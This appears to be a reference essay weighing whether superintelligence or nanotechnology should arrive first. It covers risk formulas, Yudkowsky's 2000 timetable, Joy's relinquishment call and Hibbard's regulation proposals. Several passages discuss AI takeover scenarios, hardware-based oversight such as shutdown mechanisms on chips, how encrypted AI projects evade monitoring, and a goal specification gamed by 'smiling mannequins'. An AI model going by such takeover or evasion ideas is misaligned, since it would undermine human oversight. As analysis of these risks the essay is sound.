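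He then imagined a best case for nanotechnology, in which a benign international consortium develops it, prevents accidents, builds defences against hostile replicators and lets the public use only restricted versions. Nanocomputers still spread, because they look like one of the safest products of the technology, and somebody uses one to create an unfriendly AI by brute force. Humanity survives the period of vulnerability, but the AI then kills everyone. If this story is plausible, even good defences against nanotechnology do not make it safe to develop before superintelligence.

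Yudkowsky did not expect limits on supercomputers to prevent this, because computers that are rare and expensive today become common later. He would not campaign for such limits, but he would not fight hard against them, since he did not expect a careful project to need the largest machines.

His argument assumes that better hardware leaves F unchanged. He gave a reason for thinking that hardware makes AI easier, but for friendliness he could say only that he saw no similar effect. The argument also compares a brute-forced AI with one that its makers understand. If AI researchers with slow computers would eventually have stumbled on a design they did not understand, the extra hardware only makes the danger arrive sooner.

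### The claim that nanotechnology would create the superintelligence

Robert Bradbury (1999), another member of the Extropians list, thought Yudkowsky had the order wrong. He wrote in *Re: AI Researchers: Are They Evil?* that "Nanotech creates the SI". He thought the assembler was the hard step, and that once it existed, people could go from nothing to a superintelligence with 10²⁵ times the capacity of a brain in a few weeks or months. Without nanotechnology, they would need about 10²⁴ advanced Intel chips running on the sun's entire output, and making those would use up most of the silicon in Venus.

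Bradbury's superintelligence is vastly larger than Bostrom's definition requires. At Drexler's efficiency, 10²⁵ brains would draw between 10²³ and 10²⁶ watts. The sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and the earth intercepts less than a billionth of that. Bradbury was describing a computer built from the material of whole planets, and he was surely right that nobody could make one without self-copying machines. Bostrom's definition requires only an intellect that outperforms the best scientists at everything, which might need a few times the computing power of a brain. Bradbury's post doesn't show that building one requires assemblers, so superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could still come first.

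His remark does show how much computing power would be available after the assembler breakthrough. Bostrom later called this hardware overhang, meaning computing power already available beyond what the first human-level AI needs. In 2005 the fastest supercomputer, IBM's Blue Gene/L, did 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. It could have run two copies of a human-level AI that needed 10¹⁴, and the AI's makers would have had to build more supercomputers to run more. A thousand of Drexler's sugar-cube computers could run ten billion copies of the same AI at once, or ten million copies of even an inefficient AI that needed 10¹⁷.

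*Superintelligence 27*, a discussion guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book, describes the effects he expected from faster hardware progress. People would have less time to respond, and it would be harder to limit an AI's access to hardware. Small projects would be more likely to succeed, and Bostrom expected them to be less careful. However, a fast rise in AI would make one AI more likely to become dominant, which he counted as an advantage. He concluded that faster hardware progress is probably bad.

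The advantage matters to the question of which technology should come first because an AI must be dominant to protect people from nanotechnological weapons. A large overhang would help a friendly superintelligence outgrow its rivals before they could finish their weapons, but it would help an unfriendly one in the same way. Whether the overhang is worth having depends on how likely the first AI is to be friendly, and Yudkowsky later argued that abundant hardware makes that less likely.

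### An arms race and careful AI work

Nanotechnology might also make AI more dangerous by frightening governments. A state that thinks a rival could build an arsenal in hours is unlikely to give its researchers another year to check an AI system's goals. It would also have a strong reason to use AI to design and operate weapons.

The plan of 2000 contains safeguards that would not survive such a race. Yudkowsky wanted engineers to decide the AI's goals and feared that directors, politicians or television commentators would take over. So the code would be open source, the organisation would publish its accounts, including salaries, and contracts would let the staff leave together and start again elsewhere. He was ready to move the project to Australia or China if American law became too inconvenient. A government in an arms race would probably classify the code, which would stop the engineers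 from continuing their work elsewhere and could lead to a superintelligence that obeys one state.

Yudkowsky also thought that the mere prospect of nanotechnology might set off a nuclear war. He expected such a war to set civilisation back ten to fifty years without ending it, after which the survivors would face the same race between AI and nanotechnology. He suggested storing AI research in a form and place likely to survive.

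This is a weaker reason than the one about hardware, because AI attracts arms races even without nanotechnology. Bostrom noted in 1998 that there was already a strong military motive to develop AI, and he expected people to build superhuman machines even if nobody could guarantee that they were harmless. The order matters here only if nanotechnology would make that race noticeably worse. It probably would if states believed that assemblers could build arsenals overnight, but a race over AI alone could be bad enough that developers would take little care.

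### Uploading instead of AI

Fast computers could also run copies of human minds. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom wrote that mature nanotechnology could make uploading possible by mapping a particular brain in three dimensions so that a computer could emulate it. The upload would at first think exactly as the original person did, only faster. If it needed 10¹⁷ operations per second and ran alone on one of Drexler's sugar-cube-sized computers, it would experience a year in about 53 minutes. Its makers would need a lot of computing power and a very good scanner, but they would not have to understand intelligence or design its goals.

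Den Otter preferred uploading and thought nanotechnology made it realistic. Yudkowsky's estimate that uploading would arrive in 2040 came from a paper by Ralph Merkle, and den Otter pointed out that Merkle's calculation left out nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came in 2015 and was as powerful as Yudkowsky claimed, den Otter expected uploading by about 2020, the same year Yudkowsky expected AI. If both would arrive at the same time, den Otter thought uploading was clearly better.

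Den Otter had found a weakness in the comparison. Each of Yudkowsky's dates at the current rate of progress assumed that none of the other technologies had arrived yet, so the 2040 date could not show how long uploading would take after the first assembler. Yudkowsky himself estimated four years for that, close to den Otter's five. But Yudkowsky expected a nanowar during those years, while den Otter expected people to have escaped into space first.

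Bradbury thought that whether uploading or superintelligence came first would depend on which kind of nanotechnology was developed first. If chemists learned to make self-assembling molecular electronics before anyone built a true assembler, there would be enough computing power for uploading but no easy way to turn the solar system into a computer, and uploading would precede superintelligence. If the assembler was built first, superintelligence would precede uploading.

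Den Otter wanted to be uploaded mainly because he wanted to survive. He called building a separate AI "a blind gamble" and recommended staying alive, seeking pleasure and expanding one's sphere of influence until better goals turned up. He would test risky upgrades on copies of himself, perhaps altered to lack "free will". Uploading may have been the safer plan for him, but it gives other people little reason to want him as the first superintelligence.

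Yudkowsky doubted that it mattered whether an adult mind had begun as a baby human or a baby AI. He also warned supporters of uploading against sabotaging AI projects, because a fight between the two camps would delay both technologies and make nanowar more likely.

The case for brain emulation in *Superintelligence* is more careful than den Otter's. As *Superintelligence 27* summarises it, people understand how human minds behave, an emulation might inherit human values, and the change might come more slowly. But nobody knows how a modified emulation would behave, a copy good enough to do useful work might not be good enough to keep the person's values, and humans are often not very nice. Research on emulation might also help people build AI loosely modelled on the brain before anyone had a faithful copy. Even if emulation succeeded, humanity might still face a second transition, to AI.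 Bostrom concluded that emulation probably makes the first transition safer, but he was unsure whether it lowers the total risk once the second is included.

Nanotechnology could also improve living brains. Yudkowsky listed this as a last resort for a world where nanotechnology had come first and the brute-force AI had failed. Nanodevices attached to individual neurons would increase a person's mental power, and that person might then write a seed AI or find another way out. He saw that weapons would probably come before these devices, because machines that work safely inside a skull are much harder to make than weapons that work in open air. The researchers would have to do most of the design work in advance, rely on the goodwill of whoever controlled the technology, or cut corners on safety.

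### Watching AI projects

In principle, nanotechnology could make AI safer by making secret AI projects easier to find. Freitas wanted tiny monitors throughout the environment and inside every human body to detect replicators, and a government with such machines could also look for unauthorised computers. But inspectors might find a nanocomputer and still not know what it was running. In the exchange with den Otter, Yudkowsky remarked that an AI project is much easier to run under encryption than an uploading project, since AI is mostly software.

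Nanotechnology would also make the production of processors harder to monitor. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, points out that a small number of physically concentrated factories make the world's advanced chips, and concludes that governments could influence the pace of computing by acting on those factories. Assemblers copy themselves, so anyone who had one could make processors without a factory. Monitoring this would require nearly complete surveillance, and whoever ran it would need the kind of worldwide authority that advocates of developing superintelligence before nanotechnology thought governments could not create in time.

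### Computing power without assemblers

The computing power arrived without nanotechnology. By 2026 the largest AI data centres drew roughly a gigawatt of electricity. Current AI chips do very roughly 10¹² simple, low-precision operations per second for each watt that a data centre draws. On that basis one such site can do around 10²¹ a second, about as many as Drexler's sugar cube, and enough for between ten thousand and ten million brains in Bostrom's range. (How well any software uses that power is another matter.)

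AI developers have also used their computers much as Yudkowsky feared people would use nanocomputers. To build a large model, they start with a network of random numbers and have the computer make a vast number of small corrections until the network performs well. They do not write the model's rules themselves, and they understand only a little of what goes on inside the finished model.

An assembler breakthrough could still add a large overhang, because Drexler's processor would do about 10,000 times as much work per watt as today's chips. It could also end the dependence on a few chip factories. But people can already build AI systems that they do not understand, and developing superintelligence before the first assembler does not avoid that danger.

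## Adding up the risks of each order

Bostrom argued for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology in a single paragraph at the end of his 2003 paper. If superintelligence is feasible, he wrote, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people will probably have to take that gamble "no matter what". Once a superintelligence exists, it could reduce or eliminate other existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If superintelligence comes first, humanity may therefore avoid that risk and many others, instead of having to survive nanotechnology and then superintelligence as well. He concluded that the total risk seems smallest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

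An earlier version of this argument appears in *Existential Risks*, where Bostrom introduced differential technological development, the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In 2002 he wrote that people will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, and in 2003 he added "probably". In 2002 he thought superintelligence would reduce other risks, but in 2003 he went further and thought it might let humanity avoid the nanotechnology risk altogether. He also allowed an exception in 2002 that he left out in 2003. If it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading rather than through AI, nanotechnology might be worth having first, because it would make uploading much easier.

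### The argument as a formula

Bostrom gave no formula, and the one below is this reference's own. It uses four numbers:

- S is the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if it comes first.
- S′ is the same chance if people build superintelligence after nanotechnology.
- N is the chance that nanotechnology causes a catastrophe when there is no superintelligence to prevent it.
- r is the share of N that remains once a safe superintelligence exists.

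The chance of surviving both technologies is then

Superintelligence first: (1 − S)(1 − rN)

Nanotechnology first: (1 − N)(1 − S′)

Suppose that superintelligence carries a 30% risk in either order (S = S′ = 0.30), that nanotechnology carries a 20% risk (N = 0.20), and that a safe superintelligence removes the nanotechnology risk completely (r = 0). The chance of survival is then 0.70 × 1 = 0.70 if superintelligence comes first and 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 if nanotechnology comes first, a difference of 14 percentage points.

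This result does not depend on the 30% figure. When S and S′ are equal, the advantage of developing superintelligence first is (1 − S)(1 − r)N. That is above zero whenever nanotechnology carries some risk, a safe superintelligence removes at least part of it, and superintelligence is not certain to be fatal. Even at S = 0.95, the chance of survival is 5% with superintelligence first and 4% with nanotechnology first. Humanity faces the same risk from superintelligence in both orders, but only developing superintelligence first offers protection from nanotechnology afterwards. This is why Bostrom could recommend speed without first showing that superintelligence was likely to be safe.

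### Changing one assumption at a time

A superintelligence might reduce the nanotechnology risk without removing it. If it halves the risk (r = 0.5), superintelligence first gives 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, which is still better than 0.56. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for a benevolent AI, Yudkowsky (2001) gave a reason to expect a lower r. He argued that a mind able to work out how proteins fold could design molecular machines and order them from commercial laboratories that already made custom DNA and proteins. It would have nanotechnology about as soon as the laboratories could fill the orders, probably well before any human rival. But he also thought that if many separate AIs each ruled their own territory, one would eventually turn out to be an aggressor. In that case r could be high even if the first superintelligence was friendly.

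The second assumption is that S′ equals S. If nanocomputers let careless people build AI by brute force, S′ would be higher. At S′ = 0.40, nanotechnology first gives 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, and the gap widens to 22 points. If researchers use the extra years to learn how to make AI safe, S′ would be lower. At S′ = 0.125, nanotechnology first gives 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70, the same as superintelligence first, and below that it is the safer order. If r is 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.21.

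Rearranging the two expressions gives a general test. Superintelligence should come first if

(1 − rN)/(1 − N) > (1 − S′)/(1 − S)

The left side is the factor by which a safe superintelligence multiplies the chance of surviving nanotechnology. The right side is the factor by which surviving nanotechnology first multiplies the chance of getting a safe superintelligence. Yudkowsky gave almost the same test in words on the Extropians list in April 2001, when he wrote that friendly AI should come first because success with it improves the chances of success with nanotechnology more than the reverse.

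In the example the left side is 1.25, so for waiting to be the safer choice, it has to raise the chance of a safe superintelligence by a quarter. For an optimist who puts that chance at 70%, that means raising it to 87.5%, which is a lot to expect. For a pessimist who puts it at 4%, it means raising it to 5%. If waiting doesn't change the chance, developing superintelligence first is safer however dangerous superintelligence is. But the more dangerous it is, the fewer percentage points of improvement are needed to reverse that result. People who think superintelligence will almost certainly be fatal therefore have the least reason to hurry, if they also think a delay would help even slightly.

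The two parts of Bostrom's phrase "with great care, as soon as possible" may conflict, since care takes time. Suppose extra care cuts the risk from superintelligence from 0.30 to 0.20 in either order, but the delay creates a chance p that nanotechnology arrives first, with its own risk of 0.20. The chance of survival is then 0.80 if superintelligence still comes first and 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 if it does not, or 0.80 − 0.16p on average. This is higher than the hurried project's 0.70 unless p is above about 0.62. On these numbers, the careful team should accept a delay even if it makes nanotechnology slightly more likely than not to arrive first.

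### If people could avoid superintelligence

The nanotechnology-first formula assumes that the survivors go on to build superintelligence. If they might not, S′ becomes qS′, where q is the chance that anyone builds it after nanotechnology. In the example, the chance of survival with nanotechnology first is then 0.80 × (1 − 0.30q). This is 0.56 at q = 1, as before, 0.68 at q = 0.5, and 0.80 at q = 0. Nanotechnology first is the safer order if q is below about 0.42.

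The figure for q = 0 is the most awkward for Bostrom's argument. A world that develops nanotechnology and never builds superintelligence has an 80% chance of survival, compared with 70% for a world that builds superintelligence first. In the example, superintelligence is worth hurrying only on the assumption that people cannot avoid building it.

That changes if nanotechnology is the greater danger. When r = 0, building nanotechnology first is better only if q is below (S − N)/(S(1 − N)). If N is at least as large as S, no value of q is low enough, and building superintelligence first is at least as good as never building it. The table gives the results for several pairs of guesses, all with r = 0 and S′ = S except in the last two columns, which allow for never building superintelligence.

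| S | N | Superintelligence first | Nanotechnology, then superintelligence | Nanotechnology, never superintelligence | Nanotechnology first wins if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.50 | no value |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 | no value |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

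All these inputs are guesses, since nobody has data on how often either technology destroys a civilisation. The comparison between the third and fourth columns comes out the same way in every row, and would for any other pair of guesses between zero and one, but the comparison with the fifth column changes from row to row. So somebody who thinks that superintelligence is unavoidable and that waiting does not help can settle the order of the two technologies fairly easily. Whether superintelligence is worth the risk at all depends on which danger is greater, and the answer to that depends entirely on the guesses.

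The estimates published at the time do not help much. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more. Both figures cover all dangers together, so they don't show how the risk is divided. With S = 0.30 and N = 0.20, developing nanotechnology first carries a total risk of 44%. The total is the same with S = 0.20 and N = 0.30, but in that case developing superintelligence first is better even than never developing it.

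Bostrom ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct roughly by probability, and put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. If that ranking applied directly to S and N, N would be larger than S, which is the part of the table where q is irrelevant. But he offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion. He also listed flawed superintelligence a second time, among disasters in which some advanced civilisation survives but realises very little of what was possible. S has to cover both kinds of failure, so we can't tell from his ranking whether he thought N was larger than S.

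Yudkowsky had no such doubt. In January 2001 he told the Extropians that every way he could see of developing nanotechnology ended in a short war. He calculated humanity's chance of survival by multiplying three probabilities: that AI comes first, that friendly AI is possible, and that the first group to create AI succeeds in making it friendly. This amounts to setting N to 1. If nanotechnology then comes first, humanity's chance of survival is zero whatever S′ and q are, so superintelligence is worth building even if people could easily avoid it. This is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, and it rests on Yudkowsky being unable to think of a scenario that ended well. If N is only 0.20, his conclusion depends on superintelligence being unavoidable.

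He also defended that premise, arguing that the world's networked computers already had enough power for an AI. Stopping progress would therefore not be enough. People would have to reverse the whole world's technology and keep it there forever, or a later generation would face the same problem. In the formula, this is an argument that q approaches 1 over time, since even a small yearly chance that somebody breaks a ban adds up. At 1% a year, the chance that a ban has failed is about 63% after one century and over 99% after five centuries.

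Bostrom's reason was that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. He limited this claim to technologies that don't depend on rare materials or large manufacturing plants. An assembler would meet that condition. AI currently doesn't, because it depends on huge data centres and a few chip factories, and while that lasts, a ban on superintelligence should be easier to enforce than one on assemblers. But if assemblers come first and anybody can make processors, AI will meet the condition too, and q will rise.

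The comparison also depends on what counts as survival, which no estimate of S or N can settle. Bostrom counted a permanent halt to technology, or "technological arrest", as an existential disaster. Someone who thinks humanity needs superintelligence to fulfil its potential would give a world without it much less than 0.80, perhaps nothing, while someone who cares mainly that people stay alive and free would give it the full 0.80.

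### Joy's call to give the technologies up

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, 2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, rejected the choice between the two orders and argued against developing either technology. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, by which he meant intelligent machines, because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He expected assemblers within about 20 years and computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence by 2030. He thought shields would not be ready in time and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of overly dangerous technologies by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

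Joy's precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally because they take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so by developing them it would have created new threats to itself. International conventions then banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Joy admitted that his own proposal would be harder to police. Nuclear technology had separate civilian and military uses, and inspectors could measure radioactivity, but companies would develop the new technologies for ordinary markets. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, and he wanted scientists to refuse dangerous work and report anyone who did it.

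The precedent supports him less than he thought. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme for years. The treaty may still have done good by keeping most countries from developing such weapons, and the Soviet breach did not lead to a catastrophe. But Bostrom thought a single breach involving replicators that spread in the wild could wipe out humanity.

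Joy's critics on the transhumanist side mostly accepted his description of the danger. Yudkowsky called the threats "more or less real" and the remedies unworkable. Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, dismissed global relinquishment as obviously unrealistic in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*. Kurzweil (2000) gave the fullest reply in *Promise and Peril*, arguing that nobody could give up nanotechnology as a field because it resulted from a trend towards smaller devices in hundreds of separate projects with different aims. He added that abandoning it openly would push it underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

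Kurzweil accepted a narrower kind of relinquishment. The Foresight Institute had proposed that engineers not build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Ralph Merkle had designed a "broadcast architecture", in which replicators carry no instructions and must receive them from a secure central server. Measures like these lower N in either order. If they cut N from 0.20 to 0.05, the advantage of developing superintelligence first would shrink from the table's 14 points to between three and four. But these measures would lower N mainly by preventing accidents, and those who wanted superintelligence first were more worried about war.

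In the message of April 2001, Yudkowsky answered Joy by comparing the existential risk of two policies. The first has a 1% chance of no risk and a 99% chance of a 60% risk, for an average of 59.4%. The second is certain to carry a 20% risk. Yudkowsky thought Joy would prefer the first policy, even though its average risk is nearly three times as high, because Joy could not tolerate any existential risk and so treated 20% and 60% as equally bad. He put the risk at 60% because he expected attempts at a ban to leave AI or nanotechnology to rogue factions working in secret.

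The result depends mostly on his 1% figure for relinquishment's chance of success. With the same two risks, relinquishment would be safer if that chance were above two-thirds. The result also depends on how much a failed ban would raise the risk. If failure led to a 25% risk instead of 60%, relinquishment would need only a one-in-five chance of success. Yudkowsky offered no evidence for these numbers and probably meant them only as an illustration.

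Yudkowsky was replying to Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, who had asked for a delay until people are ready rather than permanent relinquishment. Such a delay does not have to last forever, so the argument that bans eventually fail does not apply to it. Yudkowsky answered that he would need an explanation of why slowing down reduces risk, at least as detailed as his own explanation of why it increases risk.

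Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits Joy's article with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had been discussing for decades. One of these groups, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. It would be odd for someone who wants superintelligence to come first to oppose this, because a moratorium on nanotechnology alone gives AI more time to arrive first. If the moratorium held long enough, it would produce the same 0.70 as a successful rush to superintelligence, and AI researchers would have more time to be careful.

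### Hibbard's case for regulation

In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, started an argument on Yudkowsky's SL4 list with *SIAI critique*, which attacked the Singularity Institute's approach to friendliness. He thought the Institute had overlooked politics. He expected corporations and governments to build the largest AIs and have them pursue profit or power, unless a broad public movement forced them not to.

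Hibbard saw three possible policies for AI. Governments could prohibit it, as Joy wanted. They could allow it without regulation, which he took to be the view of the Institute and most people on the list. Or they could allow it and regulate it. He thought prohibition was technically impossible, because it would mean stopping technological progress worldwide, and politically unlikely, because people would want the wealth AI created. He thought leaving AI unregulated would be politically impossible once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence, and was almost certain to end in an unsafe AI. He therefore considered regulation the best of the bad alternatives.

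He considered the objection that regulation would hold back responsible projects while somebody else used AI to make grey goo. He agreed this could happen, but said a nanotechnological attack was possible without AI too. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, and thought regulation would raise the probability of an attack by much less than that. He also thought responsible projects would not necessarily fall behind, because outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government project could spend far more than any of them.

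Suppose S is 0.95 without regulation, and regulation lowers it to 0.50 but delays AI until after nanotechnology. Developing AI first without regulation then gives a 5% chance of survival, while regulating and waiting gives 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%. If Hibbard was right about the danger of unregulated AI, regulation would be worth the delay even if it lowered S only to 0.93. He agreed with Bostrom that people could not avoid AI, but he favored a different policy because he thought governments could lower S.

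Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was that somebody would do it by accident. He knew of no rules that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the rules themselves. He also saw no chance of imposing friendliness on a team that opposed it. He challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the odds.

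Hibbard proposed that any machine that learns and can perform more than a certain number of operations per second, perhaps 10¹⁵, would have to start with human happiness as its only goal. Experts in human behaviour would train it to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. To enforce the rule, governments could restrict the most powerful chips to inspected computer centres and build in a mechanism to shut them down if somebody linked too many without a certificate. The stricter version of the proposal would allow only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop such machines, while the looser version would also allow private teams, with inspectors working among them.

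Yudkowsky objected that a machine could satisfy the rule by drugging everybody into euphoria, or by filling space with quintillions of tiny smiling mannequins. Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine could predict the long-term effects of its actions. That does not answer the objection, because a machine built to produce smiling faces would correctly predict that the mannequins keep smiling. The proposal's limit on computers holds up better. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, it falls inside Bostrom's range for one human brain, so it might let some human-level AIs through, but regulators could lower it. It would fail after an assembler breakthrough, because one of Drexler's sugar-cube computers would exceed the limit by a factor of a million and could be made without a chip factory. Hibbard listed a sudden jump in computing among the "wild cards" that could upset his plan. Anyone who wants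 to regulate AI through its hardware therefore has a separate reason to hope that nanotechnology comes later.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about speed. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and superintelligence, which would give voters and officials time to react. Yudkowsky expected a sudden leap by a single project, and wrote that AIs incapable of such a leap were not the kind he worried about. He also distrusted the officials, writing that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows".

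Hibbard raised the matter again in 2006, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*. If the world needed one particular friendly design and governments were not to enforce it, he asked, did the Institute mean to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react? If not, he asked how anyone would enforce the design.

S has to cover both the chance that a careful team fails and the chance that a careless team builds superintelligence first. Suppose the careful team has a 50% chance of being first and a 10% risk of failure, and any other team has a 50% risk of failure. Then S is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.30, the figure in the worked example. If the careful team's chance of being first rose to 75%, S would fall to 0.20. Speeding up the whole field would not have that effect, because the careless teams would also finish sooner.

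## Whether anyone could change the order

Comparing the two orders is useful in practice only if someone can speed up superintelligence or delay nanotechnology. In 2000 Yudkowsky believed that a determined group could speed up superintelligence, and he drew up a timetable to show how many years sooner the group would have to develop it.

### The timetable

The timetable is in an appendix to *The Plan to Singularity* on navigation, Yudkowsky's term for the skill of choosing between possible futures instead of predicting one. The main tool of navigation was the CRNS ("Current Rate No Singularity") date, the year a technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if no other technology on the list came first.

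For nanotechnology, Yudkowsky started with Drexler, whom *Wired* had quoted in 1995 as expecting it in 2015. After allowing for other experts' guesses and for progress since then, he gave it a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and a 50% chance by 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of reports of technical breakthroughs and large new investments. Elsewhere in the plan, he wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020, but that the deadline looked more and more like 2005.

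He gave single years for everything else and left most of them unexplained. The last two columns below use simple arithmetic to show how many times faster than normal each technology would have had to develop, starting in 2000, to be ready by 2010 or by 2005.

| Technology | CRNS date | Speed-up to finish by 2010 | Speed-up to finish by 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
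| AI | 2020 | 2 times | 4 times |
| Headbands linking a brain to a computer | 2020 | 2 times | 4 times |
| People whose brains were modified in childhood | 2030 | 3 times | 6 times |
| Uploading | 2040 | 4 times | 8 times |
| Uploading available everywhere | 2060 | 6 times | 12 times |

Yudkowsky based his target of 2005 to 2010 on the nanotechnology dates. Uploading was projected for 2040, so he called beating nanotechnology with it "basically impossible". He also thought uploading would be much harder to speed up than AI. One reason is that a child whose brain was modified in 2000 would be only ten in 2010, and more money could not make the child grow up faster.

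The projected dates alone don't favor AI, though. The headbands have the same date, and the re-engineered adults, whom Yudkowsky called Zetetics, would arrive five years sooner. But Zetetics would still be people, and the most he hoped for was that some of them would be hard to corrupt, so that others might trust them with nanotechnology. He doubted that any government or company would hand over that much power. He preferred AI because he considered it easy to invest in, since it needed programmers and computers but no surgery.

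He gave no odds that AI would arrive before nanotechnology, but his ranges imply some. If the probability outside each range is split evenly between earlier and later dates, nanotechnology had a 2.5% chance of arriving before 2002 and a 17.5% chance of arriving before 2007. Linear interpolation between these points and the 2012 midpoint gives it about a 12% chance of arriving before an AI finished in 2005 and a 37% chance of arriving before one finished in 2010. If the whole curve moves two years earlier, to match his revised midpoint, these chances become 17.5% and 50%. An AI that arrived on its own schedule in 2020 would almost certainly have been too late. Finishing in 2005 instead of 2010 therefore lowered the chance that nanotechnology would come first by 25 to 33 percentage points, which is why he kept saying that 2005 would be better.

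He had been gloomier a year earlier, in early 1999, when he told the Extropians list that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it", and probably less. His realistic date for a seed AI was 2020, and he expected nanowar before 2015. His most optimistic date for his own AI project, then called Elisson, was 2006, three years after the earliest nanowar he thought possible. By October 2000 the Singularity Institute website's best guess was that its AI would reach transhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding. This last forecast assumes that the project is funded and works, whereas a CRNS date assumes that nobody tries.

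### How a small group was supposed to speed up AI

Halving the time to AI meant doubling the pace of a worldwide field. Yudkowsky thought the project could start with about $100,000, with $300,000 available to keep it going for three years. He knew of at least three people who might volunteer part-time. With so few resources, the plan could work only if the first project set off something far larger, as the early web protocols had done.

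The project would release the core of an AI system as open-source code, and its first commercial use would be helping programmers find bugs. He reasoned that computing made up half of capital spending in the United States, so any tool that made software noticeably cheaper would spread for ordinary business reasons. Companies would then pay for improvements, volunteers would contribute more, and if the AI could learn, all its users' computers would be helping to improve it. AI that writes and corrects code did become a large business in the 2020s, but the companies that built it had no connection with his plan.

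Money and volunteers speed up engineering more reliably than discovery. Yudkowsky admitted that building a mind would take more genius than any single breakthrough in history. He cited a remark by John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, that the field needed 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Yudkowsky hoped that only another 0.3 Manhattan Projects and one Drexler were still needed, and he intended to be the Drexler. If he underestimated what remained, even an entire industry making debugging tools would not have produced a seed AI by 2010.

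One of Yudkowsky's own rules of navigation also counts against the plan. He quoted "Clemmensen's Law", named after Dan Clemmensen, another member of the Extropians list, which states that the existing system is good enough to reach the Singularity, that modest changes to it will hardly alter the date, and that radical changes will probably cause enough upheaval to delay it. Yudkowsky took this as a warning against getting sidetracked into politics. Read literally, it also implies that a small nonprofit cannot gain ten years. He needed AI to be an exception, a field so neglected that a little well-aimed effort would make a large difference. This was not absurd in 2000, when he counted only one earlier attempt to design a whole mind, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko.

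### Choosing between two actions

The appendix also explains how to decide whether an intervention is worthwhile. Each action leads to a range of possible futures with different probabilities. Multiply the probability of each future by its value, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky illustrated this with two actions:

- A1 leads to nanowar with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with a probability of 50%.
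- A2 leads to nanowar with a probability of 20% and to the Singularity with a probability of 45%.

A2 makes both less likely, so it could stand for a cautious policy and A1 for a hasty one. The probabilities leave a 20% chance under A1, and a 35% chance under A2, that neither event happens. Give the Singularity a value of 1, nanowar a value of 0 and the undecided futures a value of v. The totals are then

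A1: 0.50 + 0.20v

A2: 0.45 + 0.35v

A2 is better whenever v is above one third. One reading of v is the chance that a world where nothing has been decided yet will eventually reach the Singularity. In the plan, Yudkowsky expected that, without intervention, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world. That puts v close to zero, so A1 scores higher, at about 0.50 to 0.45, even though it carries more risk of nanowar. With his 1999 figure of 30%, A1 scores 0.56 and A2 scores 0.555, practically a tie. At 70%, A2 scores 0.695 and A1 scores 0.64.

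The numbers in the example were only illustrative, and he wrote that he had never used the arithmetic for a real decision. He thought that estimates correct to within a factor of ten were enough to give clear advice, and that navigation should not be used if small changes in the assumptions changed the advice. In his own example, they do change it at v = 0.30. Hurrying is clearly right only for someone who thinks time without a Singularity is nearly always fatal.

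### Survival stations

The plan had a fallback in case nanotechnology came before AI. Yudkowsky wanted some people to be living in space before military nanotechnology arrived, in stations that were out of the line of fire, could support life indefinitely, and held enough people to grow into a full society. He put the survival of the species ahead of any individual's, including his own, because he believed that if intelligence survived anywhere in the solar system, somebody would eventually build an AI.

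He had earlier estimated that spaceships would lag three months behind military replicators, so a station built with nanotechnology would come too late. He proposed to close the gap by doing the design work in advance, so that builders could start as soon as they had assemblers. As a first step, he suggested paying for a paper on what a survival station would require. He thought the Molecular Manufacturing Shortcut Group, a nonprofit that discussed nanotechnology and space travel, was the right group to ask.

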